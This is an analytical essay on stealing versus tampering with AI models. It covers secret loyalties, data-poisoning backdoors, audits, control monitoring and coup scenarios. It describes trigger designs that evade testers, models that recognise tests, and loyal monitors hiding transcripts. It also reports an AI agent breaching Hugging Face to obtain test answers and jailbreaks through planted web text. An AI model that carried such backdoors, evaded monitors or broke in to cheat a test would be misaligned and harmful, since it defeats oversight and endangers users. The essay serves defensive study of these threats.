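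An automated filter can check every document, but false alarms become the problem. A filter that wrongly flagged one innocent document in a thousand would flag 260,000 of them, alongside at most 250 poisoned ones. A pre-training team could discard every flagged document, since losing 0.1% of the data would hardly matter. That would protect the model but not reveal whether an attack took place. Post-training datasets are much smaller, so people can investigate more of the alarms, but filters did not stop the kind of poison Draganov and colleagues produced.

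Records of where the training data came from remain useful when the filters fail. If investigators later learn that a contractor was working for a foreign state, a developer with good records can identify which models were trained on that contractor's examples, when it might otherwise have to suspect every model from the period.

### Auditing the finished model

Performance tests catch much of the cruder sabotage, but to detect subversion, auditors must look for behaviour they cannot specify in advance. Several groups have tested how well auditors do this.

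The best-known experiment is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

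The successful teams used several techniques, including searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. Asking the model directly was much less useful and, according to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the work, never succeeded under realistic conditions.

The result is encouraging for developers, who always have the weights and usually the data. It is less encouraging for a government department or a company that rents access to someone else's model, because it has the same kind of access as the team that failed. The game was easier than a real audit in one respect, because its players had good reason to think there was something to find. A developer auditing an untouched model could search for months without knowing when to stop.

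Lamerton and Roger found similar results in newer work on secret loyalties. They trained such loyalties into models and found that audits relying only on outputs mostly missed them, while monitoring the training data identified poisoned examples. They conclude that developers probably need to examine data and model internals as well as outputs.

Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detected models with deliberately planted backdoors. They consider it an open question whether a probe would work on a model whose trainer had prepared it to evade such inspection.

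Tanveer built a scanner that detects backdoors by combining several kinds of evidence, including unusual patterns in the weights, a search for possible triggers, and the model's internal activity and outputs. It can run without a clean copy of the model for comparison. On a set of 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored, and the fifth as suspicious, along with all 17 clean models.

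The scanner never labelled a clean model "backdoored", so that verdict would be good reason to investigate. But it also cleared no models, and a developer seeking permission to release one would learn nothing from a verdict of "suspicious". The test set included only five backdoored models, too few to estimate how often the scanner would miss one, and Tanveer used the same set while developing it. He presents the scanner as a tool for deciding what to investigate, which seems right, and does not claim that it can approve models for use.

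Because audits before release can miss things, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend monitoring models while people use them. In this approach, known as AI control, the developer accepts that it may never be certain a model is sound, and tries to catch and block harmful actions as they happen. Monitoring works the same way however the attacker got in. It also gives the developer a chance to see the trigger in use, which testers would have had to guess before release. But the monitor has to recognise the action as harmful. A payment to a stranger's account may be obvious, but a subtle flaw in a long program or slightly slanted advice looks much like an ordinary mistake.

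### Are secret loyalties easier to catch than accidents?

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. He gives five reasons, some stronger than others.

If defenders can work out how an attacker would install a loyalty, they may be able to rehearse the attack by installing one in a test model, studying the traces it leaves and looking for the same traces in the real model. They can't do this for misalignment that arises by itself, because there is no installation procedure to copy. An attacker probably also wants a way to check that the installation worked, and defenders might discover it. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning only that a detectable trace might exist, not that one is likely. Tanveer's results suggest that even when the traces exist, they are difficult to separate from normal variation between models.

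Banerjee also expects attackers to rely on AI systems to do the technical work. At some point a person would have to tell such a system what to do, in fairly plain language. Developers could watch for these instructions in their employees' conversations with internal models, which is much easier than interpreting the work of AI systems that may be far more capable than the developers themselves. This monitoring would miss attackers who don't need AI help, such as an employee who can write the poisoned examples alone. A company leader may also be able to get the logging of these conversations switched off.

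Banerjee's next reason is that models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person. A government that distrusted one model could give the same task to Claude, Gemini and GPT and look for discrepancies. A flaw in the methods that all the companies use, by contrast, might misalign every model at once. He says the comparison would fail if one attacker got into every leading company, or if one company moved so far ahead that no other model could check its work. He thinks the second is more likely than not. Poisoned text could also reach several companies, because they collect much of their training data from the same public websites, but it is doubtful that such text could create a sophisticated loyalty.

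Catching an attacker can also remove the cause of the problem. Once a company has traced a loyalty to an employee, it can dismiss that person, and other companies can refuse to hire them. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence than if it had found misalignment, whose cause may still be there in the next training run. Banerjee accepts that this works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute and can send someone else. Investigators must also be able to identify the attacker, and poisoned text from an anonymous account may give them few clues.

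Finally, a secret loyalty is likely to serve one of a limited number of people. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority suspects, mainly senior officials of powerful states and the leaders of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training would bring the list to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors could test a model's behaviour towards each of them, whereas nobody can list all the goals that a misaligned model might have. This is probably the most useful of the five reasons, since even the longer list is short enough for automated tests. But Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed to find the loyalty even when they knew whom it served, although knowing this helped somewhat.

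Banerjee goes too far in describing secret loyalties as strictly easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Unlike accidental misalignment, a secret loyalty has a human designer who can study the developer's tests and prepare the model to pass them. The argument is more convincing as a list of advantages that defenders could use, most of which depend on companies doing the monitoring and keeping the records.

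None of the five reasons shows that tampering is easier to catch than theft, because they compare secret loyalties with a problem that may be exceptionally hard to detect, and they do not apply to every kind of tampering. A thief has to move a large amount of data, which defenders can measure and limit, while data poisoning gives them no equivalent signal. However, a tampered model stays in the developer's hands, so auditors can examine it again later with better tools. After an unnoticed theft, the developer has only its logs, which companies eventually delete.

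### Showing that nobody tampered

After a break-in, a company has to tell its users whether the intruder changed anything. Hugging Face, whose site lets developers publish models for others to download, was more certain about its own software than about those models after an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, states that the company had verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. The company said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

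Hugging Face's software packages and images matched their expected checksums, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The intruder had gained write access to the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. Network logs also ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the intruder had read. The checksum comparison noze describes did not cover the hosted models.

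Hugging Face's account became more definite as the company learned more. By 27 July it had reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as stating that the intruder had accessed five datasets apparently connected with a hacking test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected. That conclusion is reasonable given the detailed reconstruction, but it depends on the actions the company managed to recover. According to noze, no outside investigator had confirmed the account.

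Hugging Face was also unusually lucky that the source of the breach was disclosed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible. They were apparently after the answers to a test, so they had no obvious reason to alter anyone's models. A company that finds a foreign intelligence service in its network cannot expect the intruder to come forward and explain. Even a complete set of matching checksums would have shown only that the hosted models were the ones their makers had uploaded.

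Suspicion of tampering can last for decades when nobody can settle the question. The US National Security Agency supplied the seed numbers for a standard, adopted in 2000, for elliptic-curve cryptography, which is widely used for encryption and digital signatures. The agency did not explain where the seeds came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to give itself a backdoor. The suspicion lasted until October 2026, when Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result and announced it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

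A seed is a short number, so anyone who knows how it was produced can generate it again and compare the two. A developer whose model came under similar suspicion would have to account for months of training and trillions of tokens of text. Even a developer that kept every record and could repeat the whole run would still have to persuade people that nothing in the text was meant to do harm.

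## What happens to people who use the model

Theft leaves the original model unchanged, so companies that rely on the model can keep using it, and their past work is no less reliable. The harm comes from what the thief does with the copy, and it can affect people whether or not they were the developer's customers.

Customers face one extra risk from weight theft, because a thief can study the copy to find weaknesses in the original. Someone with the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt would shift the model's reply, and can try millions of prompts without the developer seeing any of them. If the thief finds text that makes the model forward its user's files to a stranger, they could put that text on a web page and wait for customers' AI agents to read it. The attack should also work on the original, at least until the developer updates the model or blocks the text with a separate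 filter.

Tampering reaches users directly, through a product they trust, and can spread from them to people who have never used the model.

### A subverted coding agent

Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with the fullest account of how this might happen, a story set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. They think this figure is plausible partly because Boris Cherny, creator of the coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his code in December 2025. One engineer's experience at an AI company is weak evidence of how much code AI will write at banks and government contractors, but the story mainly requires that a handful of agents write most new software.

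Chinese operatives steal the credentials of several engineers at a leading AI company, work out what its data filters let through, and flood public code repositories with text that will pass them. The company's next coding agent learns to add exploitable flaws when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles that only federal contractors use. Reviewers easily miss these flaws. Some appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and others are small gaps in the code that checks who a user is.

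Within weeks of the release, millions of engineers are using the agent, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies are installing software written with its help. Most of the people at risk have never used the agent, and may simply have an account at one of the banks. Chinese intelligence agencies use the flaws in this software to take control of financial, military and industrial systems.

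By the time the AI company's researchers discover the backdoor nine months later, the agent has helped write nearly all new code. Government and industry rewrite years of infrastructure because they cannot tell safe code from poisoned code.

In the story, the agent keeps its flaw rate within the normal range for AI-written software, yet American organisations end up with an elevated number of flaws. Both can be true if the normal range is wide. The operatives might gain more from knowing what kind of mistake to look for than from the extra flaws, since they could search for a familiar kind much faster than for an unknown one.

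### Whether testers would notice

Banerjee raises the objection to his own story that testing might well expose a trigger as broad as "any American code", while a narrow trigger would affect few programs.

The strength of this objection depends on how often the backdoor adds a flaw. Suppose 5% of an honest agent's programs contain a serious flaw, and the backdoor raises this to 10% for American code. Testers who examined about 430 American programs and 430 foreign ones would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the backdoor raised the rate only to 6%, which would still add 10,000 flawed programs per million, they would need about 8,000 of each. They would also have to think of sorting the programs by country, which few people would do without a reason for suspicion.

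A patient attacker might therefore get a broad trigger past the testers. But keeping the flaw rate that low requires precise control, and someone who poisons public data can't easily adjust how strongly the model learns from it. The operatives in the story would have to use their access to the company's systems to test the model before release.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest two other designs that would be harder to notice. The operatives could choose a single passphrase and have insiders put it in particular files. In the story, China has such insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies. The backdoor could instead require two signs at once, such as American code and a certain company's name, because the developer's own tests would probably not include that name.

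Both designs give up mass compromise and attack only a list of chosen targets. An insider who can edit a company's files could also write the flaw directly, without any backdoor. But the agent would keep adding flaws after the insider left, and each would look like an accidental error by the agent. The customers of a targeted bank could suffer as badly as in the original story, but most of the economy would be unaffected.

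Banerjee suggests, as a quick idea he has not fully tested, that a narrow trigger might still reach many users if it could spread. If millions of AI agents run on the same model and exchange messages, an agent that encountered the trigger phrase could pass it to others in normal communication. This would affect users the attacker never targeted, although anyone monitoring the messages could find the repeated phrase.

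A broad trigger might also stay hidden if the model could recognise a test. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An attacker who could make a backdoor depend on that distinction would largely escape Banerjee's trade-off. However, the model would have to judge correctly almost every time, because a few flaws in the wrong test could expose the backdoor.

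### What has happened in released products

Writers on tampering cite several real incidents as precedents. None is a proven hostile change to a frontier model's weights.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling people on the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. When one user asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then ranted about "white genocide", according to SpaceDaily. People on X often ask Grok to settle political arguments in public, so its replies also reach people who didn't ask for them.

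xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This was the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. The company said that the change had bypassed its code review and promised new checks on its employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. It therefore had about three months' warning that its staff could make such changes without approval.

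If xAI's account is right, someone changed the product's instructions without authorisation, but nobody altered the model's weights or training. Users still experienced much the same thing as they would have if the weights had been tampered with. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours, which fits xAI's explanation.

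That July, in a different kind of case, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking which side the model supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanding a one-word answer. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and replied "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, it ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides.

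Willison got the model to repeat its instructions and found nothing in them about Musk. His guess at the cause was close to the explanation xAI later gave. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes the model as "systematically" consulting one person's views, but these results are too mixed to support that word. It is fairer to call the behavior an apparently unintended habit. Because it came from the model's own reasoning and not from an instruction, it resembles a secret loyalty more than the May incident does, though there is no evidence that anyone trained the model to behave this way.

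xAI fixed the problem by adding an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok, as Willison reported. This may have suppressed the habit without removing its cause from the weights. That is a reasonable remedy for a habit that anyone could see. It would be a poor remedy for a backdoor, because an attacker could train the model to obey the trigger whatever its instructions were.

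The remaining incidents involve Pliny the Liberator, a researcher who publishes jailbreaks, prompts that make a model drop its safety restrictions. Sources disagree about which model was affected. Banerjee writes in an essay that a one-word prompt containing Pliny's name jailbroke Grok 4 because the model's training data from X was full of Pliny's jailbreaks. In a later report, Banerjee and Aarne write instead that Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, through text in public code repositories.

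These are separate claims about two models, involving different prompts and different supposed sources of the data. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) described the DeepSeek R1 case five months before Grok 4 was available. That case is better documented than the Grok 4 one, about which Banerjee's essay gives little detail.

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report that R1, running without an internet connection, dropped its restrictions when a prompt told it to research Pliny's work on "liberating" models and then liberate itself. They concluded that R1 must have learned from Pliny's public repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. They inferred this from the model's behaviour, not from DeepSeek's training data. R1 might have followed the prompt as it would any other jailbreak, without having been trained on the repository. Trying the same prompt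 with an invented name would have helped settle this, but they report no such test.

A similar demonstration worked without any corrupted training. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene lyrics by getting it to search the web for text Pliny had put there months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher, told The Stack that this was indirect prompt injection, meaning that the model followed instructions in material it had retrieved.

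It is also unclear whether Pliny meant to poison R1. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "placed" the text in the repositories, but a public collection of jailbreaks has obvious uses other than poisoning. Banerjee said he knew of no evidence of intent in the Grok 4 case. But Pliny did plant text for Qwen's search tool to find, so Pliny evidently wanted models to read some of this material. R1 is a plausible case of a model absorbing jailbreak text from public data, but there is no proof that anyone aimed the text at R1.

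Even if that explanation is correct, the jailbreak had little effect on R1's ordinary users, who would never type the prompt. It gave an unrestricted model to people who wanted one, which is closer to the harm from theft. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so anyone with enough skill could already have removed the restrictions by training it further.

### Undoing the damage

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model, but the developer's customers don't have to repair past work. Any attacks the thief finds by studying the copy should also become less reliable as the developer changes the original.

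The developer can withdraw a tampered model at once, but how soon it can offer a safe replacement depends on how the attacker corrupted the model. If someone swapped the weight file on the servers, the developer can restore the approved one. If the corruption entered in post-training, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat that stage with different data. Poisoned pre-training data is the worst case, because there may be no clean checkpoint late enough to be useful. The developer would then have to find the poisoned data before repeating pre-training, the most expensive part of the work, or the new model would learn the same backdoor.

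Training the hidden behaviour out would be cheaper, but a competent attacker would have prepared for that. Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that a secret loyalty has to resist such training for the attack to last. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether anyone can remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger.

Finding the trigger would also help customers more than almost anything else. If the developer could show that the agent added flaws only to code for federal contractors, most other users could stop worrying about their own programs. Banerjee suggests running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour, which might reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of computing and would work only if nobody has altered the stored data since training.

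The method could also miss a trigger that never appeared in the data. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals.

Most organisations would probably not need to rewrite years of infrastructure, as happens in the 2028 story. The agent had been available for nine months, so older code that nobody had changed in that time would be no worse than before. Engineers could repair flaws without knowing which were planted and which were honest mistakes. They could search the suspect code with another company's model, which is unlikely to share the same loyalty. But they could not prove that they had found every flaw, and repairing the code would not remove an intruder who had already used it to get in. The SolarWinds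 hackers, for example, had copied security certificates before anyone discovered the intrusion.

Bad advice from a tampered model is harder to fix than bad code. Banerjee's examples of backdoors include one that makes a model give harmful medical advice. A patient who followed that advice may have kept no record of it, and correcting the advice later would not undo the treatment.

The developer also has to decide whether to trust newer models that learned from the tampered one. Banerjee describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although nothing in them referred to owls. The preference transferred only when the two models shared a base model. A developer should therefore be especially suspicious of its own later models if they share a base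 with the tampered one. Other companies' models that trained on its answers are less exposed to this effect, but they could still learn from openly harmful text.

### Who needs to know

After a theft, a warning is most needed by those who can prepare for misuse of the stolen copy, such as governments and security companies. Customers need one mainly if the thief also took their data or could use the copy to attack their AI agents.

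After tampering, everyone who used the model in the affected period needs to know about it, and so do the people who run software written with its help. The developer can notify its own customers, but it has no list of their customers. A hospital that bought its scheduling program from a supplier may not know that an AI model wrote part of it.

The law may not require developers to tell users that a model was stolen or tampered with. California's SB 53 requires reports only for certain incidents, and these go to the authorities rather than to users. Data-breach laws generally cover personal information, so stolen weights or subtly flawed code from a tampered model would not normally trigger them on their own. Some customers' contracts may require more.

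A full warning could also help attackers. Customers need to know the trigger to search their own files for it, but anyone else who learns it can use it against copies of the model that are still running. A description of the planted flaws would help criminals find them before engineers can fix them. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw often tell the maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing it. That would hardly work if the maintainers of millions of programs all had to know.

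xAI's handling of the May 2025 incident is a small but discouraging example. According to Platformer, someone deleted many of Grok's replies, and the company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained what had happened. It did later publish the prompts, which let outsiders look for further changes of that kind. But users had needed no announcement to see that something was wrong, because Grok was bringing up South Africa in answer to a question about a baseball player's salary. Victims of a subtle backdoor would depend on the developer to tell them, and they would need the old replies to work out what it had done to them.

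## Effects on who holds power

Weight theft and tampering can both shift power between companies or countries. In the most extreme scenario, a handful of people use AI to take over a state, and tampering contributes to that scenario more directly than theft does.

### How AI could remove a check on coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes the fullest case. It starts from the observation that nobody seizes or keeps power alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them might refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, for example, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official then dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals alarmed the public, and Nixon resigned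 less than a year later.

Forethought's forecast assumes that AI systems will outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that robots will be able to replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person. The range is wide because estimates of how much computing a human brain does differ by a factor of 10,000. If such systems did the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, a leader would no longer need those people's cooperation.

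Forethought thinks this would create three risk factors for coups: open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. With open loyalty, an institution's AI workforce obeys whoever runs the institution. An army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Leaders have legitimate authority, so it is hard to write rules that make AI systems obey them in ordinary matters but refuse to help with a coup. With exclusive access, a few people control the most capable systems and everyone who might oppose them has something weaker. The few in control might not need a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

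Of these, only secret loyalty requires tampering, but open loyalty and exclusive access make tampering easier. A chief executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model. If he also has exclusive access to the best AI, outsiders may lack the tools to detect it. The secretly loyal model could then increase his advantage by deliberately performing worse for everyone else.

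Forethought illustrates this with a fictional US government project that brings all frontier AI development under one director in 2030. The director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has those systems make every later model secretly loyal to him, and no outside organisation is advanced enough to detect the loyalty. The army buys drones and tanks that run on these models. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has combat robots surround the White House.

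Foreign states could use the same method against a rival's army, although Forethought considers AI company leaders the greater danger. Forethought also mentions that a leading developer might hack its competitors to sabotage their training, or even to make their models loyal to itself. A developer that succeeded could make its lead permanent.

Only the first step of the argument, that coups need cooperation, has much historical evidence. Nobody has seen an army or a civil service run mainly by AI, and Forethought says that all three risk factors depend on systems much more advanced than those of April 2025. Researchers have so far trained only narrow secret loyalties into models. Forethought also warns that AI systems might only pretend to be loyal to the principal, help a coup succeed, and then take power for themselves. That risk ought to discourage a cautious plotter, but might not stop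 someone who badly wanted power.

### How a loyalty could pass to later models

An attacker who makes one internal model loyal might not have to attack its successors. Forethought expects passing a loyalty on to be much easier than creating the first one. Other models or staff might detect and resist the first attempt, but once loyal systems do most of the development work, they can help hide later attempts. A loyalty that began inside an AI company could eventually spread to the AI systems of an army that has never dealt with the attacker.

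How easily this could happen depends on how much of the research AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures that the companies have published. AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents were doing 5.7 days of work for every day of human work.

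People check very little of this work directly. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of them. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so staff read about one in every one to two million. Those 50 should reveal far more than a random sample would, because the monitors and other AI systems have picked out the suspicious ones. But if those systems shared the loyalty, they could leave out the transcripts that showed it.

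The 26% figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, and the more detailed account by Pistillo and colleagues says that senior staff still make the consequential decisions. Their summary therefore goes too far in saying that the rise to 26% means companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. A secretly loyal model could influence much of what goes into its successor today, but people would still decide whether to release it. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to delegate those decisions too, and report that the companies expect to automate the whole process between 2027 and 2028.

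AI is also speeding up the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR. METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

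Faster research does not by itself help the attacker, because it could mean more new models in a given time, and the loyalty could be lost at each handover from one model to the next. If each model had a 90% chance of passing the loyalty on intact, the loyalty would have a 59% chance of surviving five handovers and a 35% chance of surviving ten. The attacker's chances improve if loyal models do enough of the research to raise that 90%, or to restore the loyalty after a failed handover. AI's growing share of research is therefore more worrying than the speed of research.

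These figures show that models have the opportunity to pass on a loyalty, but nobody has shown a model doing so on its own initiative. The closest evidence is the experiment in which researchers arranged for a preference for owls to pass from one model to another through strings of numbers. There is some evidence that a corrupted successor could get through testing. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

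### Whether secret loyalties are a separate problem

Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that technical researchers should treat secret loyalties as a distinct and neglected threat. They argue this partly by contrasting secret loyalties with open ones. If a company publishes a rule that its model must favour the company, customers can leave, journalists can object and governments can regulate. None of them can respond to a loyalty they don't know about, so the paper concludes that secret loyalties require technical solutions.

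A secret loyalty, unlike accidental misalignment, has a particular principal whom defenders can test for. It differs from an ordinary backdoor mainly in scale. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the benefit of controlling a model grows as the model gains ability and autonomy. Better planning makes a model that plans on its principal's behalf much more useful to that principal, but adds little to a backdoor that inserts one kind of flaw.

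The claim that secret loyalties are a distinct threat is convincing, at least for broad loyalties. It is harder to judge whether the threat is neglected, because research on backdoors and hidden objectives covers part of it. But Lamerton and Roger, whose paper appeared only in May 2026, say theirs were the first models built to study secret loyalties, which suggests that little earlier experimental work had dealt with them specifically.

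The claim that the solutions have to be technical is less convincing. A test for secret loyalties is of little use if the person who ordered the loyalty can cancel the test or hide the result. It can also be hard to tell open loyalties from secret ones. Banerjee and Aarne observe that news networks and social media companies already enforce some ideological alignment through editorial policies and content moderation, and that it can be hard to say where editorial standards end and enforced loyalty begins. A company might admit to a mild preference while training a much stronger one into its model. Outsiders would then know that the preference existed but would still have to measure how strong it was.

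### When theft spreads power and when it concentrates it

Theft can make power more equal or less so, depending on who had the model and who takes it. *AI-Enabled Coups* mentions theft in a footnote as one reason the number of frontier developers might grow. If one company had a model far ahead of all others, a theft would end its exclusive access and make it harder for the company's leaders to overpower everyone else. By the same reasoning, perfect protection against theft would help such a company keep its monopoly.

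The chance that theft will make power more equal between countries is a weak reason to welcome it. The thief is most likely to be a state, and a state that steals a model to match a rival does not share it with its citizens. It can also retrain the copy to obey its head of state, so the theft could leave its citizens much less free even as it narrows the gap between the two countries. A violent group that stole a model would gain dangerous abilities and be unlikely to stop others from abusing theirs. Even with the same model, a state may have much less power than its rival, because a state with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies.

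If a thief published the weights, far more people would gain access, including those who wanted help with weapons. Forethought instead proposes that developers decide what to share with whom. It recommends making strategic advice widely available, giving hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and keeping military research under the supervision of several government bodies. Sharing this way could weaken a monopoly much as theft could, without letting a thief choose who benefits. But it depends on the monopolist or its government agreeing to share.

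### Whether better security makes a race worse

Protecting weights might also encourage companies and countries to race for powerful AI. Jordan, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two imaginary worlds. In one, anyone can steal any model, so nobody can profit from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Only philanthropists would pay for it. In the other, theft is impossible and the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so everyone has a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world lies somewhere in between, so each improvement in security should make racing more attractive.

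To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that being first with a model nobody else has is worth V, that losing to such a rival is worth L, and that the two end up equal if the loser steals the model. If the chance of theft is q, the expected advantage of winning over losing is (1 − q)(V − L). Cutting the chance of theft from 80% to 40% would triple that advantage. It would also make losing more frightening, because the loser could no longer count on catching up by theft.

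Jordan admits to being confused about the question. The argument covers only one side effect and does not show that weak security would be better overall. It probably exaggerates that effect, because a thief with fewer chips than the winner does not become its equal. Companies paid for increasingly large training runs in years when RAND thought none of them could keep out the most capable states, so the risk of theft did not discourage them much.

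One reply is that security lets the leader slow down. According to *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the bigger the US lead over China, the less incentive the US has to race. Suppose the leader needs six months to turn its current model into a decisive one, and fears that a rival with fewer chips might do the same in eight. The leader can spare only two months for safety work if the rival has already stolen the current model, but 14 if the rival must first spend a year building an equivalent.

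This reply works best when one side is clearly ahead and wants to use its lead for safety. Evenly matched companies have no lead to use, and a leader might use the extra time to extend its advantage instead. Strong protection against theft could also give the trailing country more reason to sabotage the leading model by tampering with its weights, although there is no evidence yet of a state switching from theft to tampering.

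Theft also reveals how capable a model is. A government that can't see a rival's best model may assume the worst and race harder, much as uncertainty about an enemy's nuclear arsenal can encourage a country to build more weapons. A stolen copy would reduce that uncertainty, but it would also give the government the model itself. Inspections or supervised access could provide some of the same reassurance, provided the government could be confident that it was seeing the rival's best model and that nobody had weakened it beforehand.

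More information does not always make a race safer, however. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a mathematical model of two firms racing towards a disaster. If each firm can quickly detect that the other has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, greater transparency can therefore remove the outcome in which both firms stop early. That outcome returns only when detection is fast enough to make stopping self-enforcing. When trust is low, the firms always race until the disaster occurs. Real governments and companies have more choices than the two firms in the model, but it is still a reason not to assume that a leak of information, by theft or otherwise, would reduce the danger.

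These arguments about racing are all theoretical, and the effects they describe point in different directions. They are not a good reason to leave weights unprotected, especially since an unprotected model may be exposed to tampering as well as theft. They do suggest that governments should not expect better security alone to reduce competition.

### When the company's own leaders are the tamperers

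Defences against outside thieves do little to stop a chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model, because he does not need to move the weights and can probably give himself any permission he lacks.

Some defences against theft could help someone who tampers with the weights, because they reduce the number of people able to notice. A developer that fears theft will let fewer employees near its best models and divide its staff into teams that know little about each other's work. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that, by default, only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams would know what the newest systems can do. Its author guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that companies may hide rapid progress to avoid provoking competitors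 or alarming their own governments.

An executive would currently need help to tamper with a model. Forethought thinks that secretly giving a prominent model a sophisticated loyalty would be very difficult today, because it would take a lot of technical work that colleagues might notice. If AI systems did that work, the executive might need no human accomplices. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Enron and at Theranos, a blood-testing company, as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. Employees helped expose Theranos by talking to regulators and a journalist. A company whose research staff were mostly AI systems would have fewer people who could report wrongdoing.

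A smaller circle of people with access excludes junior employees with a grudge and makes it harder for foreign spies to get inside, so it protects against some tamperers but gives others more freedom. A company can restrict who may copy the weights without restricting who may know what the model was trained to do. The danger comes mainly from using security as a reason to keep both the weights and the training aims secret.

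### Who could check the leaders

Independent auditors are one possible check. Forethought wants them to see the model's internals, training data, training code with its full change history, and logs of the work, because an executive could more easily hide a loyalty from auditors who saw only the finished model. Audits with less access have mostly missed even narrow loyalties.

Outside scrutiny has advanced far enough that METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic about its models. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

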